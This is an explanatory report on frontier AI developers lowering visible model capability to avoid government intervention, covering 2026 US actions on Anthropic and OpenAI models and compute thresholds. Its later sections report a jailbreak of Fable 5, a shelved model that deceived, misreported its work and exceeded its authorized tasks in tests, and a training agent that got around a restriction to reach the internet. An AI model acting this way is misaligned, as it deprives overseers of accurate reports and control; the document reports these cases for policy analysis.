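# Holding visible AI capability below the level that triggers government intervention, and whether developers can coordinate on it

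## What does it mean to hold visible AI capability down, and why would a developer do it?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Examples are OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. These companies sell capability, so they have a reason to make each new model look as capable as possible. The risk of government intervention now also gives them a reason to hesitate. In June 2026, the US government barred foreigners from using two new Anthropic models after officials learned of a way past the safeguards on one of them, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

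A developer that wants to avoid such treatment can build less capable models, release less of what it has, or show less of it. Each of these lowers visible capability, which is what officials, rivals and the public can observe of a model's abilities from releases, reports, tests or incidents. Several developers might also agree to a shared limit on capability for a time. An agreement to limit what models can do is very different from an agreement to limit what outsiders see of them, though the two could look the same when signed.

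### From what a model can do to what outsiders see

Actual capability is what a model can do when its developer prompts, equips and trains it as well as is feasible. Testers can't observe this directly, so they search for it by trying different instructions, giving the model software tools or training it further on the task. This search is called elicitation, and testers who stop early underestimate what the model can do. The developer may then report less than its testers found, and outsiders may be able to observe less than it reported.

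In an invented example, a test consists of 100 software flaws, each of which a skilled attacker could use to break in. With the best tools and some extra training, the strongest model at a company called Northgate could exploit 80 of them. Northgate's testers, working for two weeks with ordinary tools, get it to exploit 60. Northgate then sends a confidential report to a government testing agency. The agency asked only about the version that will go on sale, which is weaker than the one the engineers use, so the report gives a score of 45. Customers get that version behind a filter that refuses most requests about hacking, and the outside researchers who try it get it to exploit 20.

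Nobody at Northgate has lied. The testers ran out of time, the report answered the question the agency asked, and the filter works. Even so, if a law applied to any model that scores above 50, Northgate's strongest model would be covered based on its actual capability or the company's own tests, but not based on the report or the public's experience.

The 50 in that law is a threshold, meaning a trigger that a government states in advance as a level. A trigger is any fact that leads a government to act, so it can also be an alarming test result or an event such as a break-in. Some thresholds refer to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A developer can't lower that number by testing less or filtering more, so how far it can avoid intervention by hiding capability depends partly on what officials have chosen to measure.

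Visible capability also depends on who is looking. It is 45 for the agency and 20 for Northgate's customers. The four figures don't always come in descending order, because a user who finds a way past the filter can raise the public's figure in an afternoon, with no change to the model, and might even find something that the company's testers missed. Something like this lay behind the June order. According to Kahn, Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and would draw similar abilities out of models that other companies were selling without restriction. If Anthropic was right, the officials were reacting to a change in what they could see of one company's product, when comparable abilities were already on the market.

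### Restraint, gated release and concealment

If an outsider knows only that Northgate's product exploits 20 of the 100 flaws, there are at least three possible explanations. Northgate may never have built or trained a more capable model, which is restraint. It may say openly that it has a better model but give it only to chosen users or block some of its abilities for everyone else, which is gated release. Or it may have a better model and keep officials or the public from learning of it, which is concealment.

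Anthropic's releases of June 2026 are a clear case of gating. The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model* describes two products with the same underlying architecture. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with restrictions on cybersecurity and biology, and released Mythos 5, without those restrictions, to only about 50 vetted partners. Anyone who read the announcement knew that the stronger version existed. The developer of an open-weight model cannot limit access this way, because anyone can download and run the model's trained parameters.

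Under restraint, the developer has no stronger model for a thief to steal or for its engineers to use. Under gated release or concealment, it has one and can use it for its own research, a practice called internal deployment. A government worried about theft or an accident inside the laboratory therefore faces the same danger in both of these cases, though under gated release it at least knows which developer has the model.

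Real conduct will not always fit one category. Companies routinely say nothing about a model still in training, which leaves officials uninformed for some weeks, whatever the reason. A developer that tests lightly is a harder case. It can truthfully report that it found little, but if it tested lightly because it feared what it would find, it was concealing capability. An outsider would struggle to prove that.

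### What a developer might want to avoid

"Intervention" ranges from requests for information to limits on a model's release. At the light end, officials ask for information. The US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection and competition agency, is investigating companies across the AI industry, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. A stronger measure is testing by a public body or by outsiders whom the developer lets in. In the closest form of testing, an embedded evaluator works inside the company with access close to that of an employee. Officials may go further and delay a release or restrict who may use the model. Export controls are one legal tool for this, and they can apply even within the United States. The June order covered foreigners there, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

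Licensing would shift the burden to developers, who would need permission before training or releasing a model. The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* calls for a licensing system and criticizes the United States for not having one. A government could go further and compel developers to act. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, examines the Pentagon's threat in February to use a wartime-style procurement statute to make Anthropic supply its technology on the military's terms.

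The government could also take partial or full ownership of AI developers. President Trump told *TIME* that he "might" take public stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, modeled on the government's stake in the chipmaker Intel, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Some people openly advocate full nationalization, in which the state takes over the companies, including Ackerman (2026) in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*.

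These interventions are only roughly ordered by how much they take from the developer. The government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of Intel and received no board seat, whereas an export order, which transfers no shares, took two products off the market in an evening. A developer that fears losing control should perhaps worry less about who owns its stock than about who decides what it may release. A developer that only wants to avoid a takeover can let officials see a good deal of its capability, but it must stay far below official notice if it wants to avoid every test.

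### Reasons to stay below notice, and reasons to be seen

Control matters to these companies, and Anthropic has taken steps to keep it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its application to sell shares to the public, describes a structure in which a company organized by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and a trust of financially disinterested people can elect most of the board. These arrangements protect the founders' plans against shareholders, but not against a government that can forbid a release.

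Another motive is to avoid a militarised race. A striking display of capability might bring the armed forces into a laboratory, and a foreign rival might then do the same. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* gives some support to the worry about a rival's response, arguing that if the United States treats frontier AI purely as an asset to deny to China, Beijing will take every tie between a laboratory and the government as evidence of containment. It is less clear that hiding capability would help, since a rival that suspects a hidden programme may race harder than one that can see a modest programme.

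A developer may also want time to make a model safer, to wait for legislators to write rules it can accept, or to extend its lead. Outsiders would struggle to tell which of these it is doing, and in each case officials have less time to respond.

However, investors and customers reward displays of capability. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic’s Biggest Competitive Advantage Just Became a Huge Liability* (2026), published the day after the June order, told investors that an AI company's value depends on increasingly capable models, but that a breakthrough may be worth less than they assumed if it brings restrictions. Anthropic's valuation has not suffered much so far. A funding round before the order valued the company at $965 billion, by Kahn's account. The Commerce Department later lifted the restrictions, and Mint reports that the share offering could value the company at $2 trillion. The same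 report puts government contracts at under 1% of Anthropic's revenue, so the company can evidently do without the government as a customer, though it still needs the government's permission to serve everyone else.

The difficulty for a developer is that buyers and government officials read the same announcements. When Anthropic introduced its first Mythos model, it argued that the model was too dangerous to release broadly. Buyers can take that as a claim of quality, but to a defence official it is close to a description of a weapon. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher whom Kahn quotes, remarked that if a company keeps calling its product a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word".

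However, Anthropic had been in an open dispute with the Pentagon since February over military uses of its models, and some observers saw the June order as punishment for that. If they were right, a quieter announcement might not have prevented the order. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official, said he could not tell whether it was punishment.

The share offering shows the same tension. Anthropic warns prospective investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, which also lists possible nationalization among the political risks. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also tells investors its stance on safety could bring "political backlash". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the company played the danger down,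 and complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that it wants to sound as much as possible like a normal company. Both readings are possible because the document has to attract capital without frightening officials, and anyone can download it.

### How the idea developed

The best-known forecast of state involvement is *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former employee of an AI laboratory. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In his account, officials respond to what they see. Models improve in visible leaps, scientists and executives come to agree on where this leads, and the first frightening demonstrations follow, such as a model that helps novices make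 biological weapons or hacks critical systems by itself. The government then steps in, and the laboratories merge more or less "voluntarily". He did not think this required literal nationalization, and suggested that the companies might remain private and work under defence contracts, as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

If Aschenbrenner is right about the mechanism, a developer could delay the project by withholding the demonstrations. But he also expected that the discovery of Chinese spies inside the laboratories might trigger it, and hiding a model's capability would not prevent that. He also did not want a delay. He thought the project was inevitable, and that it would be better for the government to start early, with a couple of years to secure the laboratories and prepare its officials, than to start in the middle of a crisis.

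Cheng (2024), in *Soft Nationalization*, doubted that there would be a single project. By then the industry had drawn more than a trillion dollars of private money and employed tens of thousands of people, and its laboratories were closely tied to other parts of some of the world's largest companies. Cheng expected the government to get what it wanted through one measure after another, such as inspections, approval of large training runs or board seats, with takeover as a last resort. On this view, there is no single threshold for a developer to stay below. Holding down its visible capability might spare it one measure but leave it exposed to the next.

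One reader replied that the obstacles would disappear if officials became frightened enough. That is a fair point, so the argument again depends on what officials see. Events up to October 2026 look more like the steps Cheng described than like a merged project, although the date Aschenbrenner predicted has not yet arrived.

In March 2025, a post on LessWrong, a web forum where people discuss the risks of AI, considered whether AI companies could evade government oversight. The author imagined officials turning up at each laboratory and asking, unofficially, to follow its progress. They would probably mention the legal consequences of refusing, since existing laws on the export of military technology are broad. The head of a company might pretend to comply while hiding its progress, or might fight in court, but the author expected both to fail. The company's staff and leaders live within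 the government's reach, so hiding could succeed only if the technology advanced very quickly.

The author disclaimed any expertise in law or government, but the point about jurisdiction is strong. However, it applies to a government already determined to take control. A developer that keeps its best results quiet may be trying to prevent the government from reaching that decision, and the post's argument does not show that this must fail. Whether such secrecy would be right is a separate question, and Daniel Kokotajlo's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* argues that it would not be.

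No frontier developer appears to have said publicly that it conceals capability to avoid intervention. This is weak evidence about what developers do, since a company with such a policy would have good reason not to announce it. Anthropic has publicly taken the opposite position. While protesting the June order, it repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a statutory process with clear rules and a basis in technical fact.

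## What has led governments to step in?

The United States had no statutory process for AI models when Anthropic asked for one in June 2026. Forrest (2026), in *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released*, found executive orders and export directives but no overarching federal regulations. Federal officials chose the triggers for intervention case by case and published very little about them. The European Union and several American states have instead set legal thresholds, mostly based on training compute, that trigger duties to test and report. A developer that wants to avoid intervention has to deal with both these thresholds and the case-by-case decisions of federal officials.

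### From an objection to an executive order

The first federal intervention over a model's capability seems to have been an informal objection. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first of its Mythos models, on April 7. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in consultation with US security agencies, gave the model to 12 companies and then to about 40 more so that the companies could repair their software before attackers found the flaws. At the end of April the White House told Anthropic that it opposed adding about 70 more companies. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* attributes this to an unnamed official who spoke to Bloomberg, and gives two reasons for the objection, security and a shortage of computing capacity. Anthropic rejected the second reason, and Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic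 problem* (2026) quotes its spokesperson as saying "Compute is not a constraint".

Herrera and Nolan report that the objection ended within weeks, when the administration approved a list of 111 organizations, many of them abroad. No one has reported that the model became less capable in that time, so officials were apparently considering who would hold it as well as what it could do.

On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, after the White House had postponed a nearly identical draft in late May (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns only one kind of dangerous capability, skill at attacking computer systems. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency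 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for that skill and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models count, after consulting other officials.

The same agencies had to design a voluntary process. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still under development is covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". A developer that follows the official text therefore can't give customers a private preview first and bring in the government just before the public launch. Some accounts, including Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), instead describe the 30 days as coming before general release.

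Chatham House also cites a report that an earlier version allowed 90 days and that lobbying shortened the period. But secrecy about the benchmark may matter more to a developer than the length of the review. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned that this secrecy gives the government some discretion to widen or narrow the review without public notice.

Section 3 of the order rules out using the new process as a basis for mandatory licensing. But the order leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

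### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released the two models on June 9. It had told the government about the plan several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak (a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards) in Fable 5.

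Herrera and Nolan reconstruct the next two days, mostly from unnamed sources. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. On June 12 the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to act. Axios reports that at least five other companies had also called senior officials by then.

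Anthropic received the formal directive at 5:21 that afternoon, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It could not reliably tell which users were foreigners, so it had taken both models offline for everyone by that evening. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter allowing a list of approved organizations to use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He reserved the right to change the list at any time. The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

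Commerce could move this quickly because it used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that, unlike a license application, such a letter does not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments (S&P Global, 2026).

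The legal basis for the letter is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreign nationals in general. The essay also questions whether letting a foreigner query a model is an export, since the user never receives the model's parameters or source code. Commerce could answer that a foreign laboratory can train its own model on the replies. The essay finds that answer hard to reconcile with existing rules, which do not treat potential access to a technology as a release of it.

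A developer might well win that argument in court, but Anthropic had 90 minutes. Weak legal authority therefore protects developers less than it seems to, because a company that is right about the law can still lose weeks of sales.

### What worried the officials

Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The public record supports at least four explanations, with different implications for a developer trying to avoid the same treatment.

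The best-documented reason is the jailbreak. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, wrote publicly that the administration had told Anthropic about it and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had refused to fix it. The outcome fits this explanation, because Anthropic added a filter against the reported technique and put the same model back on sale.

It is less clear that the jailbreak exposed anything dangerous. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tried the exploit task on eight other models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and reported that all of them could do it. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the government's response was out of proportion.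 If Anthropic and Moussouris are right, officials reacted because a safeguard failed on a model they already feared, even though the abilities the jailbreak exposed were ordinary.

That fear concerned the model's underlying capability. An unnamed administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos, and that any model at that level or above would have to go through the administration. This was the closest anyone in government came in June to describing a threshold, though it was a comparison with one company's product. But capability alone does not explain the timing, because selected companies had been using a Mythos model since April and officials knew that Fable 5 was coming.

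Concern about foreign access is a third possible reason. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites one unnamed person who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials never raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that Anthropic had told officials it was adding about 50 organizations to the approved list of 111. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of Chinese ties. According to the same report, the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

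Lutnick's letter of June 26 fits this account because it refers to "diversion risks", the danger that a controlled item ends up with the wrong user. But export law deals with transfers to foreigners, so he would have had to use those terms whatever his real concern was.

The fourth explanation is politics. The administration had already labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after their dispute over military uses, a label it had never before given an American company. Sacks denied that the dispute played any part. He has some support, because within two weeks officials asked OpenAI, which had no comparable dispute with the government, to limit its next model. But they did not order OpenAI to comply under threat of civil and criminal penalties, as they had with Anthropic.

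Kessler later gave the committee a more general reason. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He said such assessments are the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If that account is fair, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards whose failure had supposedly prompted the order.

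Most plausibly, officials acted when they did because of the jailbreak, and acted so forcefully because they were already worried about the model. Concerns about foreign access probably contributed. A weaker model might have avoided the order, but so might the same model with a better filter, fewer partners or an owner on better terms with officials.

### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI's case is closer to an intervention triggered by capability alone. In June, the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked the company to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. The article's unnamed source said officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like"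 capability.

OpenAI confirmed on the record that the government had requested the limited preview, but said such a process should not become the long-term default. About 20 companies took part at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported that CAISI ran further tests and that OpenAI released the model broadly on July 9, 13 days after the preview began.

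Accounts differ on whether OpenAI needed permission. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had given a green light. A White House official disputed this, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that the decision belonged to the company. That accurately describes the June 2 order. But Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary path, and after June 12 his meaning would have been clear to frontier developers.

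OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month. They acted on what they learned, so in that sense the company's openness led to the delay. The delay was short, though, and a surprise after launch could have hurt the company much more.

### Which test officials might be applying

*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes two ways to decide when a model needs controls. Under a capability-based approach, a dangerous ability is enough, while under an incremental-risk approach officials ask whether the model adds materially to what an adversary can already do with other tools. Anthropic made an incremental-risk argument in its defense in June.

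Northgate, the invented company, has a model that could exploit 80 of 100 software flaws. If officials consider any score above 50 too dangerous, Northgate's position doesn't change when a competitor releases a model that scores 75. But if they consider only how much Northgate's model adds to what is already available, the competitor's release makes it much less alarming. A company that fears intervention would then have a reason to let a competitor release first.

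Hoefer thinks there is a serious case for both the incremental-risk approach and the capability-based one. Controls on a widely available ability burden American firms and deny an adversary little. But no government can recall an ability once it has spread, and waiting for proof that it is new may mean acting too late. He also expects agencies to drift toward the capability-based approach because it is easier to run, since judging incremental risk requires up-to-date knowledge of every comparable model. CAISI can already test models, but the government has published no standard for which test results would lead to a restriction.

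### The August framework and the September Accord

The administration could have published one in August, when the executive order's 60 days ran out. On August 4 it presented the framework to leading AI companies at the White House, and they agreed to it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that officials did not plan to publish it. Most of what is publicly known comes from unnamed people familiar with the process.

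By their account, the framework applies to closed models, whose parameters the developer keeps private, if they show state-of-the-art capabilities and present a national security risk. One person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either term. Developers can submit a model for up to 30 days before release, and several officials from across the administration share the review.

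Officials reportedly asked to receive models as close to launch as possible, which would leave them less informed about earlier versions that developers use internally. During the review, the developer's employees would reportedly have only limited access to the submitted model. That could slow internal deployment for a month, so a developer that submits a model may lose some research time as well as sales.

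Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework. Nolan notes that this could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders, since they would face fewer obstacles. The framework would also leave out the Chinese open-weight releases that worry US officials most. Some smaller American developers fear that they will be hurt instead, because customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Critics who disagree about how much regulation there should be agree that the framework's secrecy is a problem. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, objected that a rulebook can't protect the public if only technology companies know what is in it.

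On September 29 Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These commitments cover how a company supervises itself, but don't specify how capable a model can be before officials object.

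### The numbers in European and state law

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act (2024), a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and so to pose systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition or learning that it will. It must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can argue that its model is an exception.

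The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP on other grounds, including test results and the number of users. It can also change the threshold as technology improves. The threshold is therefore better understood as a presumption that leaves the Commission some discretion.

California's SB 53 (2025) sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. The heaviest duties fall on large developers, defined as those that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Large developers face fines of up to $1 million per violation.

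New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same two numbers, takes effect in January 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois' SB 315 also combines compute and revenue tests. The revenue tests spare small companies and universities, but they are unrelated to how dangerous a model is, so two companies could train identical models and have different duties because one sells more.

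None of these state laws requires developers to get permission before releasing a model. A developer that crosses a law's threshold faces publicity, paperwork and possible fines, which are much less severe than losing two products in one evening.

### Why lawmakers count compute

Lawmakers would presumably prefer to regulate capability directly, but a capability score depends on the test and on how hard the testers try. Training compute is easier to measure. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and an outsider with access to the developer's records can check the calculation. It has also been a fair guide to capability, since larger training runs have generally produced more capable models.

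A common rule of thumb estimates the compute needed to train a language model as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the fragments of text on which the model trains. If Northgate trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, it uses about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is just over the European threshold and about an eighth of California's.

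Now suppose that Northgate's researchers find a way to produce an equally capable model with a third of the compute. The total falls to 4 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the European threshold, but the danger is the same. Such progress makes any compute threshold more lenient each year unless officials lower it.

Compute can be misleading in other ways. A small model trained on a large model's answers can pick up some of its abilities with a fraction of the compute. A developer can also get more out of a finished model by letting it work longer on each problem, without adding to its training compute. And a model trained only on biological data may be dangerous at a much smaller size. To account for this, President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump revoked in 2025, set the reporting threshold at 10^23 operations for such models and 10^26 for others.

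The events of June show another limitation of laws based on training compute. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so such a law would treat them the same. A jailbreak doesn't change a model's training compute either. Regulators can use compute to decide which models to examine more closely, but it gives them little help in judging whether a particular release is safe.

### What a developer can know in advance

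The triggers differ in how much a developer can learn about them before it acts.

| Trigger | Measure | Who decides or measures | Do unreleased models count? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or designation on wider grounds | Developer counts; Commission can designate | Notice can fall due during training, but purely internal models are generally outside the law | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security |
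| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | Developer | Yes, including models in internal use | Published safety plan, reports to the state, fines |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Same compute and revenue figures | Developer | Yes, once training has begun | Published safety plan, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Executive Order 14409 | Classified cyber benchmark | NSA director | Yes, if the developer submits them | Voluntary review of up to 30 days before partners get access |
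| August framework, as reported | State-of-the-art closed model with a national security risk | Several administration officials | Yes, but mainly when close to launch | Review of up to 30 days, limited staff access |
| Request on GPT-5.6 | "Mythos-like" capability, according to one unnamed source | White House offices, with CAISI testing | Yes | Limited preview, then broad release |
| Commerce directive of June 12 | Officials' judgment of the risk of spreading the model | Commerce Department | The directive named two released models | License needed for foreign users |

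A developer can plan around the numbers in the first three rows. To avoid California's law, it can limit a model to 9 × 10^25 operations and keep a record. It may have to give up some capability, but it knows roughly how much.

A developer can't do this with the federal triggers. If the NSA's threshold corresponded to 50 on Northgate's test, a model scoring 45 would be safe, but Northgate knows neither the NSA's threshold nor its test. It could leave a wide margin and give up capability that wouldn't have triggered intervention, or leave a narrow one and risk an order after launch. The executive order lets Northgate ask whether a model under development is covered, and officials may share their assessments with developers. But the company has to show officials the model to get an answer, so asking would reveal any capability it wanted to hide.

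Officials may reverse even a favorable answer. They knew about Fable 5 before its launch and reportedly raised no objection, but they issued the directive three days after the launch.

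## How can a developer lower what others see, and what does each way leave unchanged?

A developer can lower the capability officials see even if it can't find out where they would draw the line. It can train a less capable model, keep a strong model for itself and a few partners, release a strong model with some abilities blocked, or test and report less. Only training a less capable model lowers actual capability.

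In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI weakened, withheld or blocked several models, and mostly said so. They gave safety reasons, and the decisions alone don't show that they also wanted to avoid regulation.

### Training a less capable model

Anthropic did something close to this with Claude Opus 4.7, which it released in April 2026, a week after announcing Mythos Preview. At the launch, Anthropic said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training, meaning it tried to make the model worse at hacking without making it worse at everything else. It wanted to test new cyber safeguards on a less capable model before releasing anything like Mythos widely.

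The announcement doesn't describe the method or give a measure of its success, but there is some indirect evidence that it had an effect. Anthropic reports notable gains in software engineering over the previous model, Opus 4.6, while Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, judges the two models' cyber abilities to be similar. Better programmers are normally better at finding software flaws too, so the experiment may have limited the model's cyber abilities. It is hard to say by how much without a version of the model trained in the ordinary way for comparison.

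Weakening a model in this way also makes it less useful to defenders, because finding a flaw in order to fix it takes much the same skill as finding it in order to break in. Anthropic also put a filter on Opus 4.7 and invited security professionals to apply for verified access. Lifting a filter for trusted users doesn't give them an ability that the model never acquired.

Anthropic's staff were already using Mythos Preview, so Opus 4.7 did not represent restraint by the company as a whole. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, explains why that matters. A company can end the risks from customers' use by withdrawing a model from sale, and the risks from internal use by telling staff to stop using it. But once the trained parameters exist, someone can steal them, even if nobody trains the model further.

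A company that really holds back therefore gets more safety than it would from any other route, but it also gives up more. It loses the sales and whatever help the stronger model would have given its own researchers.

### Keeping a model inside the company or among a few partners

Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to partners doing defensive work. In the model's system card, which describes its abilities, tests and safeguards, Anthropic wrote that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, so general sale could also have sped up attacks.

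According to a footnote, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, did not require this decision. Outsiders could not have predicted the decision from the policy, and Anthropic could presumably have reversed it without breaking the policy.

The decision limited access to the model but did little to lower its visible capability. Anthropic published a system card for it, which it had never done for a model it wasn't releasing generally, and the card described a "striking leap" in cyber ability. By the end of April, the White House was objecting to wider access, even though almost nobody outside the partner companies had used the model. To avoid this kind of attention, a developer would have to withhold information about the model as well as the model itself, which would mean concealing capability.

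OpenAI went further with GPT-6.1 Astra and didn't release it to anyone, though it had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization and telling users about its work.

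OpenAI had made GPT-6.1 Astra less "lazy", or less likely to give up on hard tasks. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between a more persistent model and one that would reliably avoid unsafe or unauthorized steps. The company's stated objection was therefore to the model's behavior. A less capable model that behaved the same way might still have failed the same tests, which a more capable but better-behaved model might have passed.

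Shelving the product also left the underlying model intact. OpenAI plans to train it further for later versions of GPT-6, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. But the company missed a launch on the eve of its developer conference, the same day Anthropic released a new model.

### What a company can do with an unreleased model

Kwon and Casper (2026) describe in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* how internal deployment differs from selling a model. Employees often use a version that complies with any request, because refusals get in the way of research. They may also give it powers that no customer would get, such as permission to change experimental code, launch training runs or call on other AI systems.

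Some of that work goes into building the next model. Kwon and Casper quote Amodei as saying Claude is playing a "very active role in designing the next Claude". If so, holding back a release slows a company's visible progress more than its actual progress, and its research can speed up while outsiders see no change.

METR lists three dangers that remain when a company keeps a model to itself. Someone may steal it, an employee may misuse it, or the model may pursue goals that nobody intended. Tests just before a public release come too late if staff have already been using the model for months. METR therefore wants companies to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use. It concedes that thieves are less likely to go after a model they don't know about.

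With Mythos Preview, Anthropic took some precaution against the last of the three dangers. Before letting staff use an early version widely, it held a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's own systems, its first such review of any model.

An incident at OpenAI shows that the danger is real, because a model that was not on the market still reached the internet. On September 20, an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself using software tools) that was supposed to be working offline got around a restriction during training and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. The model was not GPT-6.1 Astra, and no customer was using it.

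### How long outsiders wait

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Kokotajlo guessed, without offering data, that developers typically announce a frontier capability three to nine months after it first exists. He expected this delay to grow as companies improved their security and used AI to automate more of their research.

With Mythos Preview, the public learned of the model's hacking abilities well before it could use a comparable model. Anthropic's staff could use an early version from February 24, and the company announced the model six weeks later, on April 7. The public got a model of that class on June 9, fifteen weeks after staff did, when Anthropic released Fable 5, a newer model with its hacking abilities blocked.

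Six weeks is well below Kokotajlo's range, but that figure counts only from February 24. Some of the model's abilities must have existed earlier, because Anthropic saw early signs of its strength during training. Anthropic also chose to publish, whereas outsiders would have no dates from which to calculate a similar figure for a company that kept silent.

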